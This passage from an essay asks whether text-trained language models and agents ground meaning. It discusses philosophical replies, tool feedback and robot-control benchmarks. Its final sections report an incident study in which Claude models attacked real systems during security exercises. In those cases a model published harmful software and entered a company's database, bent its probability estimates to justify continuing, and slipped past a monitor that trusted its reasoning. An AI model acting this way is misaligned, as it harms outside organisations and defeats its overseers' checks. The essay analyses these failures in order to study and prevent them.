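2. The octopus receives only form, as a language model does when it trains on text.
3. Nobody can work out the connection from form alone.
4. The octopus therefore cannot learn meaning, however many messages it reads.

Most of the dispute is about the first and third premises. The bear example does little to settle it, because the octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about bears and can give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could reply that the model is reproducing what people who understood bears wrote. Good advice is compatible with both views, so the argument depends on what meaning requires.

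### Meaning from other words and other speakers

Van Duijn and colleagues describe three replies. Piantadosi and Hill reject the first premise because they hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. People have concepts of justice and prime numbers without having perceived either. On this view, a model that knows a backup is a copy, and that a copy survives the deletion of the original, already has much of the concept of a backup.

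Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a speaker can refer to something without having had contact with it. Someone who has never seen the Andromeda galaxy can still refer to it, because other people established the name and passed it on. A language model might inherit reference in the same way from the people who wrote its training text. This argument works less well for a folder that someone created this morning, because its name has no public history, though the agent could inherit the reference from the user who typed the name. But referring to the right folder doesn't give the agent knowledge about it, and the agent could still be wrong about whether a copy exists.

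Pavlick replies that researchers should examine the models' representations instead of relying on thought experiments. In an experiment that bears directly on the third premise, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" or "north", in a grid written out as text. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers had rotated the whole grid, but it failed when they scrambled which word went with which direction. The model had apparently learned from text how directions relate to one another, and a few examples were enough for it to apply that structure to a particular grid. The maps of places and dates inside Llama-2 are similar evidence.

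Other results suggest that models depend on the wording of text more than people do. GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. Reasoning models do much better, though the probability of the answer still affects them. In a 2022 survey, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

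### Causal history without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: reference to things in the world, links to perception and movement, relations among words, shared understanding between speakers, and a connection to facts. They argue that the grounding problem is about reference. Their answer draws on philosophical theories that explain what a state represents in terms of its causal history and function.

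A fuel gauge illustrates the idea. Its needle moves with the amount of fuel, and the manufacturer installed it for that reason. The needle therefore represents the fuel level, and is wrong if it sticks at "full". The gauge does this without a body or any senses beyond a float in the tank. A tree's rings also vary with its age, but nobody put them there to indicate it, so they can't be wrong about it.

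Training could give a language model's internal states a similar function. Coelho Mollo and Millière think reinforcement learning from human feedback is especially important. If people reward accurate answers, training keeps some internal states because they correspond to how things are, not only because they help to predict text. They conclude that a text-only model can achieve reference, and that a model also trained on images might fail to. They don't claim that such a model understands anything.

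The argument is weakest where people give the feedback, because they reward answers that seem accurate. A state might then acquire the function of tracking what convinces a rater. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which became common after the paper appeared. When a model learns to program by running its code, the reward depends on what the code does, so a persuasive explanation doesn't help.

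### What tool feedback adds

Even someone who rejects all these replies can accept that an agent gets correction from its environment. If it calls a function that doesn't exist, the error message depends on the software installed on that machine, whatever the agent expected. Salman and colleagues carefully limit the sceptical view to the claim that text prediction does not "by itself" establish a dependable connection between symbols, actions and consequences, and a tool call adds an action and a consequence to the text prediction.

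Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument, since an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it has received feedback on its use of "file" and "delete". An agent on a command line has better grounding for these words than for "bear", because it can inspect and change files and running programs.

Agents can also use feedback to give meaning to symbols they invent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played unfamiliar games without instructions. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model had to learn what its shorthand stood for in each new game by making moves and checking whether its rules still held, because no text could have supplied that meaning.

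A test that the agent wrote itself provides weaker correction. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that a shop applies discounts after tax, and writes both the billing code and its test on that assumption. The test passes. This result is a real consequence of running the code, but unlike a customer's complaint, it gives no evidence of the shop's policy.

Feedback also has less lasting effect on an agent than on a person. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that it reaches the model mostly as text in the prompt, and changes the weights only if developers later train on the record. Without continual learning, a note that a company's "archive" command deletes the original can correct the agent's later behaviour, but the network's representation of "archive" does not change. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that tests whether acting changes such representations.

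### Language models controlling robots

Controlling a robot tests grounding in perception as well as in consequences. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which general language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

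| Model | Successful episodes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. It succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes on the other seven tasks. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

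The successes show that an agent can learn a physical task from a few attempts and use notes and code to apply what it learned in a new room. It can do this without any change to its weights, and without developers adding a learned world model like the one LeCun's colleagues built for a robot arm. But the successes don't show that text is enough, because these models also accept images. It is also unclear whether the lack of a world model caused the failures. Cloth bends in ways that are hard to predict, but it is also hard to hold, so a robot that predicted its movement perfectly could still drop it.

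Performance depends a lot on how the model controls the robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) compared several methods using earlier models. When models directly controlled the movements of an arm in a simulated kitchen, the best completed only 5.5% of tasks. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, although the researchers paused the simulation while the model decided what to do. Models did much better when they gave high-level commands, such as "walk forward", to a separate network already trained to move the robot. The part that helped most was therefore a policy, which is a learned skill, rather than a world model.

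The same experiments show that acting and checking helps, but has limits. On two simple control tasks, newer models did about as well as older ones on the first attempt, and most of their advantage appeared on later attempts, after they had seen what went wrong. But models still failed at tasks that required a long sequence of commands without feedback, or a stable memory of where things were. An accurate world model would help with the long command sequences. Balancing a robot in real time would also require about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the robot would fall before the agent could respond.

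Agents perform worse without feedback. A report on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes simulated tests of four general models, including GPT-6 Astra. Without information about how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 17 to 36. In another test, a model put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had access to its history, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed placement.

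In another of these tests, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. After a one-sentence hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could connect the word "pot" to the image, but it had not worked out what its grip would do. The hint's success suggests that the model could make the movement but lacked, or failed to use, knowledge that people often write down.

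General models now compete with systems built for robots. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index from Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranks language models first and second. But on physical robots, the best one fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding ability would predict, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times the predicted odds. Playground suspects that developers have trained the newest models specifically on robots. If so, their success comes partly from physical experience learned in training and is weaker evidence for what text can teach.

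### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

An agent can receive plenty of feedback and still fail to learn from it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

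In July, Anthropic described three of the cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It thought then that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked access details, which the model used to enter a company's database. Throughout the incident, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence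 as real after only about 1% of its actions.

The model therefore had the knowledge to interpret each result correctly, but the context changed how it used that knowledge. It treated the outside systems that installed its software as scripted parts of the exercise. Bayes' rule shows why this way of thinking is so hard to correct. For an observation e,

odds(real | e) = odds(real) × P(e | real) / P(e | simulated).

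Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 999 that its surroundings are real. If each observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, ten independent observations bring the odds to about even. But if the agent assumes that the simulation imitates the internet perfectly, every observation is equally likely either way, so the odds never change. A second model, an internal research system, tested at length whether its internet was real and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the incident.

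### World model, values or instructions?

The instructions were at fault because they contained a false statement about internet access and didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to interact with. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task, the model stopped at once 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. Clearer instructions would have helped, but the model's recent activity weakened their effect. Agents in the goal-drift experiments similarly copied their past behaviour.

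Mythos 5 seems to have been able to predict consequences adequately. Early on, it wrote that publishing the software in the real repository would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the repository was probably simulated. Its mistake was about the current state, so a separate world model that started from the same belief would also have predicted no harm.

But a false belief is only part of the explanation. In one experiment, Anthropic added evidence that the surroundings were real just before the model committed to the plan. The model then wrote that the surroundings might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated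 way to publish it in 22% of replays. The model seems to have given some weight to avoiding harm to outsiders, but not enough to stop when it only suspected it might harm them.

The model's beliefs may also have shifted to suit its plan. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when the researchers asked why it was continuing. Suppose that solving the exercise has a value of 10 and attacking a real organisation has a value of −400. At a 5% chance, continuing has an expected value of 10 − 20 = −10. At 1.5%, it is 10 − 6 = 4. An agent that adjusts its beliefs in this way can get its plan past any valuation layer that relies on them. Similarly, when Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the incident, the monitor read the model's reasoning, accepted that the environment was simulated and missed the attack.

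Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. This was a failure of reference in the ordinary sense, since the name referred to one thing in the prompt and another on the real system. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its values therefore responded to information about permission, but it had hardly looked for any.

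Anthropic calls the two underlying problems biased reasoning and recklessness. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Developers don't have to rely on the model to judge whether its surroundings are real. Before an exercise begins, a harness can check whether a machine can reach the internet, and it can block the connection regardless of what the agent believes.
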